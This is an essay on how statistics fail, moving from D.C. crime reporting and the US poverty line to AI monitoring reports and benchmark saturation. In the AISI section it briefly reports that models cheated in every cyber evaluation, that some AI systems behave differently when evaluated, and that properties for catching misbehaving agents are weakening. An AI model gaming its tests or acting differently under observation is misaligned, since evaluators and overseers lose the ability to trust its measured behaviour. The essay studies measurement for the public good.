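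NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* says that an internal investigation led to the proposed firing of 13 senior officials but did not find that the chief had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. The department once had a unit outside the patrol command that checked classifications and could send reports back, but closed it around 2013. The inspector general examined these controls but did not test whether the figures were accurate.

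The fall in crime was probably still real. In answer to the Republican report, House Oversight Democrats pointed to emergency-room admissions and gunshot sensors, which police commanders cannot reclassify. FOX 5 DC's *End-of-year crime data released for DC* (2026) reports police figures for 2025 in which homicides fell 32 percent and assaults with dangerous weapons fell 10 percent. If commanders had been hiding more and more assaults, recorded assaults would probably have fallen faster than homicides. The comparison is not conclusive, because the scandal may have led officers to record assaults more fully in the second half of the year.

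Homicide figures are under as much political pressure as any crime statistic, but they are usually reliable because there is a body, relatives ask questions, and a medical examiner who does not work for the police records the cause of death. The crime researcher Thomas Abt told MPR News (2025) that "the more serious the crime, the more reliable the data".

Campbell named the census and the American cost-of-living index as relatively immune, and wanted researchers to find out why. The census was immune partly because politicians had hardly used it until recently. The cost-of-living index has automatically determined the size of millions of pensions since the 1970s, but the people who collect the prices gain nothing from a high or low figure, and they collect so many that changing a few would make little difference. The monthly unemployment survey has the same advantages, and in 1971 the White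 House targeted the people who explained the numbers rather than the interviewers.

The Washington police had none of these protections in 1970. The officers who valued stolen property worked for commanders whose jobs depended on the crime total, thousands of thefts fell close to the $50 cutoff, and hardly anyone compared the police values with the insurers'.

The victim survey may have held up because its interviewers have no stake in the crime rate, or because it is too small to give reliable yearly figures for most cities, so police chiefs don't lose their jobs over its results. Campbell expected that if officials used surveys to judge local services, neighbourhood organisations would campaign to get people to answer in a particular way, just as they campaign for votes.

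## The American poverty line

Unlike Washington's crime figures, which went wrong because police officers changed what they wrote down, the official American poverty rate is calculated carefully every year. But the Census Bureau still compares people's incomes with a line that an economist drew in the early 1960s, using a 1955 survey of food spending. Federal officials have been trying to raise or replace that line since 1968. In 2025 the line for a family of four was $32,970, which had about the same buying power as the 1963 line of $3,128.

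### Three times the cost of food

Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, wanted to compare how often different kinds of families with children had too little money, not to define poverty for the whole country. *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds and Their Subsequent History* (Fisher, 1992) shows this from her papers and the records of federal committees. To make the comparison, she needed to know how much was too little. Experts had an agreed standard of adequacy for food, but not for housing, clothing or transport. The Department of Agriculture published food plans at four prices, and the cheapest, the economy plan, was for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low".

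In January 1965 Orshansky, in *Counting the Poor*, set out the method. For a family of four not living on a farm, it goes roughly like this:

1. Price the food. The economy plan cost about 70 cents a day per person, or $1,022 a year for four people.
2. Find the share of income that families spend on food. The 1955 survey put it at about a third of income after tax.
3. Divide the food cost by that share, which is the same as multiplying by three. The result is $3,066.

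Her exact calculation allowed for the ages of the children and gave an average of $3,128. She used a multiplier of 3.7 for couples, and set the line for farm families at 60 percent of the usual figure because they grew much of their own food.

One third was the average share of income that families at all income levels spent on food, although people often describe it as the share that poor families spent. Orshansky imagined an average family that had to cut back, and assumed it would reduce food and all other spending by the same proportion. Once its food spending had fallen to the cost of the economy plan, she assumed the rest of its spending would also be just adequate. She had no data to test this.

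The line is very sensitive to the share of income that families are assumed to spend on food. Another survey, from 1960–61, put the share at nearly a quarter, which would have raised the 1963 line to about $4,170. If the share were a seventh, the multiplier would be seven and the 1963 line about $7,300. The same change would raise the 2025 line to about $76,900, assuming the food plan had risen in price as fast as everything else. Many Americans would not call a family with that income poor, so updating the multiplier is not an obvious remedy. The method also becomes less reliable as the share shrinks, because an error of one percentage point in the share moves the line by about 3 percent when the share is a third and by about 7 percent when it is a seventh.

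Orshansky called her standard "arbitrary, but not unreasonable". It was austere, since a mother who followed the plan had about 95 cents to feed four people at a meal. But it was close to where others at the time put the poverty line. Fisher found that eight of twelve poverty lines that experts proposed between 1959 and 1964 were between $3,000 and $3,500 for a family of four. A later researcher used Gallup polls to estimate where the public would have put the line in 1963, and got $3,108.

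### How a research tool became official

When President Johnson announced his War on Poverty in January 1964, his economic advisers counted any family with less than $3,000 as poor, whatever its size. An elderly couple with $2,900 was therefore counted as poor, while a couple with four small children and $3,100 was not. This bothered Orshansky, and she extended her own lines to the whole population. She counted about 34.5 million poor people, compared with 33.4 million under the advisers' rule. Her count included about 15 million children, while theirs included 10.8 million.

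The government could thus adopt a better measure without having to explain a jump in poverty. In *The Poverty Measure* (1988), Orshansky thought this was perhaps the main reason officials accepted it. She also credited "an accident of timing", because her earlier article was circulating just as the new Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the War on Poverty, needed a definition. She had offered two poverty lines and preferred the higher one, which used a food plan that welfare agencies had long relied on. In May 1965 the office adopted the lower one to concentrate on "the hard-core poor".

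Orshansky and her colleagues expected to raise the poverty line as living standards rose. In April 1968 the Social Security Administration proposed an 8 percent increase, using a newer version of the economy food plan, and technical staff from the other agencies agreed. By June the Office of Economic Opportunity and the Council of Economic Advisers had rejected the position their own staff had taken. The change would have added 2.8 million people to the 1967 poverty count. It also "would have affected budgets and/or rules and regulations to a serious extent", according to a memo that Fisher quotes, because the Office of Economic Opportunity was already using the line to run its programs. The budget bureau stopped the increase in July.

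A committee then reviewed the line. The economic advisers' representative told it that, politically, one "simply could not increase the poverty level" in a year of good employment. Others wanted a fixed standard for measuring progress. The committee kept the 1963 figures and decided to raise them each year with consumer prices. This was an improvement, because officials had been adjusting the line by the price of the economy food plan, which in some years had not risen at all while other prices had. In August 1969 the budget bureau made the result official by telling all federal agencies to use it for statistics. Orshansky said in 1970 that the decision "tends to freeze the poverty line".

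After the Census Bureau reported in May 1971 that poverty had risen, the Nixon administration changed "poverty" to "low income" in the titles and table headings of the Bureau's publications. The change lasted about four years. In 1973 a group of federal specialists recommended recalculating the line every ten years, but nobody acted on the recommendation. A 1976 report to Congress showed how much the line depended on judgement. Using a more expensive food plan and multiplying its cost by five, both of which the report's compilers thought reasonable, would have more than doubled the line and classified about a third of Americans as poor.

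In 1981 the government dropped the lower poverty lines for farm families, and also the separate lines for families headed by women, which the Justice Department had found discriminatory. The committee behind these changes had wanted changes that people would not see as having much effect on the number of poor.

### Rights that depend on the line

The Social Security Administration, the economic advisers and the budget bureau had all rejected using the line to decide whether a particular family should get help. But Orshansky's figures varied with family size, which made them convenient for that purpose. The Department of Health and Human Services now publishes a simplified version, the poverty guidelines, which programs use to decide who is eligible. By 1988 these programs included food stamps and school lunches. Under a 1974 law, Congress also used the number of children below the line to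 divide education money among states and school districts.

In a June 1998 memo, Rebecca Blank, an economist in the Clinton White House, wrote that some programs set their eligibility limit at 100 percent of the poverty guidelines, some at 135 percent and some at 185 percent. A program could in principle offset any change in the line by choosing a different multiple, but Congress had written the multiples into law, and they were hard to change quickly. Raising the line would therefore make more people eligible for all these programs at once, and lowering it would take help away from people who had a legal right to it. Legislators who put a fixed number into a law on AI may create the same difficulty.

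This is the main difference from Britain's unemployment figures. Although the British claimant count depended on the benefit rules, it wasn't used to set anyone's benefit, so the statistics office could make the survey its headline figure in 1998 without changing what anyone received.

### What critics wanted to change

The Hamilton Project's *Improving the Measurement of Poverty* (2008) reported "almost universal agreement" that the official poverty measure was flawed. CEPR's *Measuring Poverty and Economic Inclusion* identifies two widely shared complaints: the line is far too low to live on, and the government doesn't count non-cash help or tax credits as family income.

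These complaints call for changes with opposite effects. Raising the line would increase the poverty rate, and counting more kinds of income would lower it. In 1983 President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, publicly urged counting non-cash benefits at their market value, which was the method under discussion that gave them the highest value. The Census Bureau then planned a closed meeting of eight economists, but a congressman and several anti-poverty groups sued to open it to the public, and the bureau cancelled it. Opponents also had a good technical objection, that if medical insurance counts as income, the line should include the cost of medical care. Otherwise, being ill would appear to lift a person out of poverty.

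The National Research Council's *Measuring Poverty* (1995), written by a panel that the National Academy of Sciences set up at Congress's request, tried to change both the poverty line and the measure of family income consistently. The panel would have based the line on what families actually spent on food, clothing and shelter, plus a little more, updated it every year from new data, and varied it with local housing costs. It would have added food stamps and similar benefits to income, and subtracted taxes, child care, other costs of working and medical bills. The panel acknowledged that no scientific test could settle how high to set the line, and suggested a range of $13,700 to $15,900 for a family of four in 1992, when the official line was $14,228. It also wanted a review every ten years, with the old and new figures published side by side during any change.

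The panel's range looks close to the old line, but the panel was comparing it with a narrower kind of income, from which it had already taken taxes and expenses. The poverty rate would have risen. In June 1998 White House officials debated what to do about this in Domestic Policy Council's *Benchmarking the NRC-Based Income and Poverty Measures* (1998), a draft memo. One option was to adopt the panel's method but set the line wherever it would reproduce the existing national rate. The memo gives the effect on poverty rates for 1996, in percent:

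| Group | Official | New method, same national rate | New method, middle of panel's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13.7 | 13.7 | 18.0 |
| Children | 20.5 | 18.1 | 23.8 |
| Elderly | 10.8 | 15.6 | 20.4 |
| Black Americans | 28.4 | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| Northeast | 12.7 | 14.3 | 18.8 |
| Outside metropolitan areas | 15.9 | 13.5 | 17.5 |

Even if the national rate had stayed the same, some groups would have looked much better off and others much worse, and any program that followed the new figures would have moved money between them. The officials also feared blame. They wrote that the administration "may be held accountable for estimates that poverty is really higher", and that they would lose the political protection of a nonpartisan panel if they matched the old rate. The memo does not record their decision, but the official measure did not change.

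Blank pointed out that a new poverty line need not change program spending much. Officials could set it to produce the same national poverty rate as the old line, then convert it back into its equivalent in cash income and use that for the guidelines, which would stay very close to the existing ones. She acknowledged that this method would not protect particular groups or regions from losing out.

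### The supplemental measure

In 2011 the Census Bureau began publishing a second poverty rate, the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which largely follows the panel's design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), the government finds the median amount that families spend on food, clothing, housing, utilities, telephone and internet, takes 83 percent of it, and adds 20 percent to that for other needs. The resulting threshold nearly equals the median (0.83 × 1.2 = 0.996), before adjustments for family size, housing costs and whether the family owns its home.

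The two measures gave these poverty rates for 2025, in percent:

| Group | Official | Supplemental |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Under 18 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 18 to 64 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| 65 and over | 9.8 | 15.4 |

Older people have the highest medical bills, which explains much of their higher supplemental rate. Work expenses raise the rate for adults under 65. For children, tax credits and food benefits roughly offset the higher line. In 2024, 16.7 million people were poor only by the supplemental measure and 6.9 million only by the official one.

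The official and supplemental poverty rates can also move differently. In 2025, the official rate fell from 10.7 percent the year before to its lowest level since the series began in 1959, while the supplemental rate did not change. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* shows that part of the reason is how the government updates the poverty lines. The poverty rate also fell in 2025 under a version of the supplemental measure whose line rises only with inflation.

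The government still treats the supplemental rate as a research statistic and does not use it to decide who gets help. In 2023 another National Academies panel recommended making a revised version of it the main national figure, but the old rate was still official in 2026.

### Is the old line worth keeping?

Defenders of a fixed poverty line can point first to its consistency. If the line rises whenever families spend more, the poverty rate can stay flat while poor people become better off, and a government trying to reduce poverty may never appear to succeed. Measured against a fixed line, poverty among people over 65 fell from 28.5 percent in 1966 to 14.6 percent in 1974, mainly because Congress had expanded Social Security.

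The old measure is also simpler, so it leaves less room for error. The supplemental measure requires the Census Bureau to estimate taxes and the value of benefits. Its 2025 figures include about $42 billion of food stamps, but the program's records show about $96 billion, so the figures probably understate how many people food stamps keep out of poverty. The Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States* notes that the government reissued the supplemental poverty lines for 2019 to 2024 in July 2026, after finding coding errors.

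The case against the official rate is stronger. The series is less consistent than it looks, because Congress now gives poor families much of their help through tax credits and food benefits, which the official rate leaves out. By the supplemental measure, tax credits kept 6.1 million people out of poverty in 2025. When the government temporarily expanded tax credits and other aid during the pandemic, the supplemental rate fell in 2021 and rose in the next two years, but the official rate did not fall in 2021. A member of Congress who looked only at the official rate could have concluded that the aid had not reduced poverty.

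The long series is a good reason to keep publishing the old rate, as the 1995 panel recommended for a transition, but not to keep it as the official one. It has stayed official because program rules refer to the line, every replacement would make some group look less needy, and the president in office when a higher rate appeared would get the blame. No agency had the job of keeping the line up to date, either. Fisher notes that after 1969 the Census Bureau published the figures, but nobody had primary responsibility for the definition.

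In December 1967, before the line was official, Orshansky's superior, Ida Merriam, proposed a way around some of this. She suggested publishing two lines for a few years, one that rose only with prices and another that also rose with the country's productivity. The government has published something like that pair since 2011, but by then it had been tying programs to the first line for more than forty years.

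## Public reports on AI: the AI Index, the OECD's scales and Britain's monitoring

No welfare program uses AI reports to decide who gets help, so the people who compile them can change a measure without taking money from anyone. They can therefore make changes more easily than the officials who wanted to replace the American poverty line. But hardly anyone has to act on these reports.

Public monitoring of AI takes at least three forms. Stanford University compiles the AI Index, a yearly volume of statistics from many sources. The OECD asks experts to place AI systems on scales of human ability. The British government publishes a dashboard about its AI plan and runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models directly.

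| | Who pays | Who chooses the measures | Who interprets them | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Donors to a Stanford institute | Its editors and a steering committee of academics and company staff | The same people | Nobody |
| OECD scales | Member governments | The OECD and a group of experts | The same experts, who give the ratings | Nobody |
| British dashboard | British government | The government | The government | The departments carrying out the plan |
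| AISI's tests | British government | AISI | AISI | Nobody in particular |

### How Stanford compiles the AI Index

The AI Index first appeared in 2017 and grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now publishes it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, came out in April and has more than 380 pages before the appendix. Its nine chapters run from research and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion. The Index's scope resembles that of *Social Trends* and the American indicator volumes of the 1970s, but those were government publications.

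Most of the AI Index's figures come from other organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, supplies data on models, and the consulting firm McKinsey surveys businesses for the Index. GitHub, which hosts software projects, supplies data too, as do LinkedIn and Lightcast, which hold data on jobs and skills. Albert Biderman found in 1966 that most official statistics were by-products of running government programs. Much of the Index is similarly a by-product of running companies. LinkedIn, for example, has data on skills because its members list theirs on their profiles. This makes the Index strong on hiring, investment and software, and weaker on anything that no company has a reason to record. The McKinsey survey had no respondents in China, one of the two countries that produce most of the leading models.

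The editors describe the Index as independent, and say this matters because organisations with a stake in AI produce much of the data about it. But some of those organisations have ties to the Index. Five of the 18 steering committee members have company affiliations, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. The project's web page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, says the institute relies on philanthropic support. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, an unofficial guide, lists Google and OpenAI among the 2026 funders.

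These ties do not seem to have kept unflattering results out of the report, which gives Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fewer than 50 points out of 100 for transparency. The editors also publish their raw data, so outsiders can check the charts. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect an influence on which subjects get a chapter, because they can check only the charts that the report includes.

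The AI Index interprets its figures more freely than *Social Indicators, 1973* did. It opens with fifteen conclusions, including that responsible AI is not keeping pace with what the technology can do. But the co-chairs' message ends by inviting readers to "explore and decide for yourself".

### Tests that developers leave blank

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter on safety and fairness, starts from a list of 14 qualities that AI systems ought to have, such as privacy, robustness and human oversight. The editors took most of the definitions from international guidelines and then looked for data on each quality. They found little, and they say there are no standard data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time.

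Two of their tables show that developers report far fewer results for safety and responsibility tests than for general ability tests. Each table lists nine benchmarks for the same seven well-known models, with a tick where the developer has reported a result. The general ability table has 36 of 63 possible ticks. The safety and responsibility table has five, three of them for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

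The editors add that an empty cell does not necessarily mean a company is ignoring the subject. Developers run their own safety tests and hire people to attack their models, but they seldom publish results that can be compared across companies.

A blank is stronger evidence of neglect when a workable measure exists. Nobody has a general score for fairness, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a medical one. But StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model can be talked into giving harmful help, has been available since 2024, and only one of the seven developers reported a score. Any developer can run a public test, so the most likely reason the other six left a blank is that nobody required them to publish a score.

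The Index also reports a fall in openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while the chatbot maker xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and their models' effects on the world. An average over thirteen companies can also change when the list of companies or the questions change, so the 18-point fall is only a rough measure of the decline in openness.

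Even scores that are published regularly can be hard to compare. On a test of whether models invent facts when they summarise news articles, the best models had error rates of 1.3 to 2.9 percent in the 2025 edition and 1.8 to 5.4 percent in the 2026 edition. The two lists cover different models, so the rise doesn't show that AI became less reliable. On another test, with 6,000 questions from law, health and other fields, "hallucination rates" run from 22 to 94 percent. "Hallucination" means different things in the two tests, much as "unemployment" did in Britain's two unemployment rates in the 1990s.

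Results also depend on how a model is tested. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings for ordinary use on the AILuminate benchmark, but every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

### Counting incidents

The Index resorts to counts of incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of such cases, recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The OECD's separate monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

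The two totals differ so much because the organisations collect cases differently. Human editors check every entry in the database, which is slow and favours English-language news and well-known events. The OECD uses software to search news in many languages. Both counts have risen sharply, and HAI treats this agreement as a sign that the rise is real.

But both counts depend on journalists. Like a crime, an AI incident has to pass through several stages before it is counted. Somebody has to be harmed or nearly harmed, realise that AI was involved and tell a reporter, who has to find it worth a story. If reporters have become more interested in AI since 2022, both counts would have risen even if the harm had not.

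McKinsey's survey is a partial check on the news counts because it asks organisations directly about AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent reported at least one. Among those, the share reporting three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent. The problem may therefore have grown mainly inside organisations that already had it, which is a less dramatic change than the news counts suggest.

The survey also misses harms that no firm would list as an incident of its own. In 2025, for example, criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that he was in love with them.

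None of these counts adjusts for how many people use AI. HAI estimates that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years. If use doubles while incidents rise by half, the risk per user has fallen. Criminologists routinely divide crimes by population, but there is no agreed denominator for AI incidents. Counting users would give someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same weight as a bank that uses AI to run its lending.

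### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, start from a list of human abilities. The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. They chose nine abilities, five of them mainly intellectual: language; creativity; problem solving; critical thinking, which shares a scale with metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking); and memory, learning and knowledge, which are combined in one scale. The other four are vision, social interaction, robotic intelligence and manipulation (handling objects).

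Each ability has a five-level scale, with a short description of what a system at each level can do reliably. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, level 1 covers tasks that people widely consider solved, and level 5 means performing as well as humans do in real settings. The levels between them run from narrow, specialised systems to more general ones. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators* traces this order partly to research on how children's minds develop.

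To rate a system, experts gather results from formal tests and benchmarks, add their own judgement and decide which description fits. Other specialists then review the ratings. The experts put OpenAI's GPT-4o at level 3 for language because it could work with several kinds of input and had an advanced grasp of meaning, but it also made up facts and had little ability to keep learning. They placed robots lower for manipulation and robotic intelligence.

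The experts settled these ratings in November 2024, and the OECD published them seven months later. They appear to be its latest, and by December 2026 they were two years old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. The OECD calls the scales a beta version and has asked for help in improving them.

The experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the 2025 release and printed in a later technical volume. Sheldon and Land expected government agencies to avoid subjects like this, but there was also a good reason to leave the scale out, since no test for machine consciousness is generally accepted.

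The OECD (2026) used the scales to compare AI with what different occupations require. The smaller the gap between AI's level and the level a job needs, the more "exposed" the job is, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Office and administrative work has the smallest total gap, followed by factory production and by food preparation and serving. The OECD stresses that exposure is not a forecast of job losses.

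Kitchen work's high ranking for exposure to AI is odd, since by HAI's figures robots succeed at only 12 percent of household tasks. The way the gaps are combined may explain it. Suppose AI is at level 2 in manipulation and social interaction and at level 3 in language. A kitchen job needs level 4 in manipulation and nothing else that AI lacks, so its gap is 2. A mediator needs level 4 in both social interaction and language, so the gap is 2 + 1 = 3. If the total is the sum of the gaps, the kitchen job counts as more exposed, although AI cannot do the essential part of it. Adding the gaps also assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which nobody can know when the levels are defined by written descriptions.

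The organisation also publishes the OECD.AI Index, which it uses to compare countries' AI industries and policies (OECD, 2026). The index has little to do with these scales.

### Starting from a concept or from the data at hand

Cobb and Rixford advised people to decide what to measure before gathering data, and the OECD did so. As a result, its framework should last longer than any test. HAI reports that models went from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent of the human baseline on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in one year. When models reach the top of a test, the OECD's experts can replace it with a harder one and keep the same description of level 4. The framework also requires the experts to address abilities such as social interaction, for which developers have few tests and little reason to write any.

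But a scale built on human development assumes that anyone who can do the hard tasks can also do the easy ones, which is roughly true of children but much less true of AI. HAI notes that a Google model earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model could read an analog clock correctly only about half the time. Experts who rate such a system by what it does reliably will understate its strengths, while those who rate it by its best performance will hide its weaknesses. Five levels are also coarse, so a model could improve a great deal and stay at level 3.

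The OECD's report also describes a study that started instead from how people use AI, matching millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to a standard American list of the tasks in each occupation. The method was quick and recorded what people actually did with AI, but it covered only chat and could not compare AI with the full range of human abilities.

Sheldon and Freeman's advice to collect data first and build theory later is harder to follow in AI, because data from three years ago describe systems that almost nobody uses now. But a framework without new ratings goes out of date just as fast, and the OECD's has had none for two years. HAI's chapter on responsible AI successfully combined the two approaches. If its editors had started from the results that companies published, they would not have known which cells were empty.

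The OECD's scales would probably be most useful as a fixed list of questions, with new ratings every few months. That would mean paying experts continuously, but the OECD would not need to repeat the work of agreeing on the framework, which took up most of the five years it spent on the scales.

### A government's report on its own plan

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) dashboard, which went online in January 2026, shows progress on each action in the government's plan to build up and use AI. Unlike the publishers of the other reports, the government can act directly on what it publishes. If an action falls behind, ministers can ask the department concerned to explain. Santa Monica had the same advantage when it measured its own vehicles.

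A list of actions mostly measures the government's work, which was Wilbur Cohen's complaint about American statistics in 1968. If one action were training a certain number of civil servants to use AI, the dashboard could show it as complete once they had attended the course, whether or not anyone worked differently afterwards. The government also chose the actions, decides when each is finished and publishes the result. Officials can make the record look good without falsifying anything, by writing actions that they are confident of completing. The record therefore shows little about how AI is affecting Britain, and it would be a mistake to read it as a social report.

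### Britain's tests of hacking ability

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began testing models in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 by late 2025. Until then it had shared the results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published its first public overview, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says is meant to "cut through hype and misinformation". The overview's subjects include cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, safeguards and AI's influence on people.

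In its hardest cyber tests, AISI has an AI model try to break into a simulated company network, called a range. One of the first, The Last Ones, represented a small, weakly defended company, and the model started with a foothold inside. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The newer version kept the same name, so anyone who followed only official launches would have missed the change.

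AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The designers followed many recommended defences and did not plant a way in, as they had in earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

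| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

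The result does not mean that any member of the public could have done the same. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Twelve runs is also a small sample, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would still solve twelve in a row about once in twenty tries. These limitations do not change the main finding much, because the older model failed every time on the same network. Company networks often go unwatched at night, so an attacker who got round the safeguards, or had a model without any, could also face an undefended network.

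The range also gave little warning, which is more worrying for monitoring. Within one generation of models, the score went from zero to success in every run, and AISI's staff, who knew the models well, did not expect it. Smaller measures that move gradually give earlier notice. AISI also estimates a "time horizon" for cyber tasks, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate means nearly a threefold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one, so a yearly report using the old estimate would have been wrong by a factor of two by the time the next edition appeared.

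AI systems can also distort the tests that measure them, a problem that unemployment surveys do not have. In Washington, it was the police who distorted the crime figures. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Elham Tabassi, a measurement expert on the AI Index's steering committee, points out that some AI systems behave differently when they are being evaluated (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI also found many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent to be weakening, some faster than it had expected.

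AISI's great advantage is that it collects its own data. Stanford's editors have to leave a cell blank when a company does not report a score, whereas AISI can run the test itself. It needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the public release. It needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, and it has tested one of these, Kimi K3, jointly with its American counterpart.

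AISI's weak point is that it belongs to a government department that also promotes AI. In the 1970s, officials distrusted social indicators from an office with its own interest in the figures. So far AISI has published alarming results promptly, at least since December 2025, but outsiders cannot tell what it chose not to publish in the two years before.

### What officials do with the reports

Stanford says on its web page that senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have referred to the AI Index, and that newspapers and scholars cite it widely. In 2026 its staff presented the new edition at the Brookings Institution in Washington. This shows that the Index is well known, which *Social Indicators, 1973* never was, but not that it has changed a decision, since officials can quote a figure to support something they have already decided. Nobody appears to have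 questioned officials about the Index as Caplan and Barton questioned them about the 1973 volume.

There is even less evidence for the OECD's scales. The OECD hopes they will inform discussions about what schools should teach, but says they do not prescribe decisions.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers have tended to neglect forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how their own choices would change the outcome. They suggest agreeing in advance which observable events should make a government reconsider its plans, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect.

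The clearest official response was to Zero Energy. After the results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their computers, told them to reassess their resilience. The centre had reviewed the design of the range, so it knew what a successful attack on it meant. This fits Judith Innes's view that people use an indicator when they have helped to develop it. But advice is a mild response, and it will be some time before anyone knows how many organisations followed it.

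The broadest international effort is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 specialists contributed to the main report, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio's team has also issued updates between the main editions, such as the *Second Key Update* (2025) on safeguards and risk management. The panel gives only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any policy. Avoiding endorsements probably helps to keep so many governments involved, but it also means that no government has to respond to the report.

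Al Jazeera reported that in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He needs the agreement of governments that compete with one another in AI, while Mondale could not get even one legislature, the US Congress, to require a yearly social report.

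## AI benchmarks that stop being informative

Whatever framework governments agree on after Guterres's appeal, they will need measurements of what AI models can do, and a benchmark can wear out in less than the year he gave them. This usually happens in one of three ways:

- **Saturation.** Models score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.
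- **Leaked test material.** Developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet. If that includes a benchmark's questions or answers, a high score may show only that the model remembers them.
- **Faulty scoring.** Correct answers fail, or wrong ones pass.

One fault in a benchmark can hide another. If the answer key to a 100-question test contains 10 mistakes, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90, and the test will seem able to measure further progress. A model that saw the faulty key in training could score 100 by repeating its mistakes.

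### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has had all three problems. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its tasks come from bug reports and requests that programmers had already dealt with in 12 open-source projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django. The model gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. To pass, its change must satisfy tests that the old code failed without breaking anything that already worked.

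Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they released a model. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its safety policy, so a misleading score mattered for safety as well as publicity.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for the reason. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as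 a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. Another 26 tested for things outside the description. For example, one problem described a single bug but had tests for three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best model at the time. The benchmark would then have been almost saturated, even though the best model still failed nearly a fifth of the problems.

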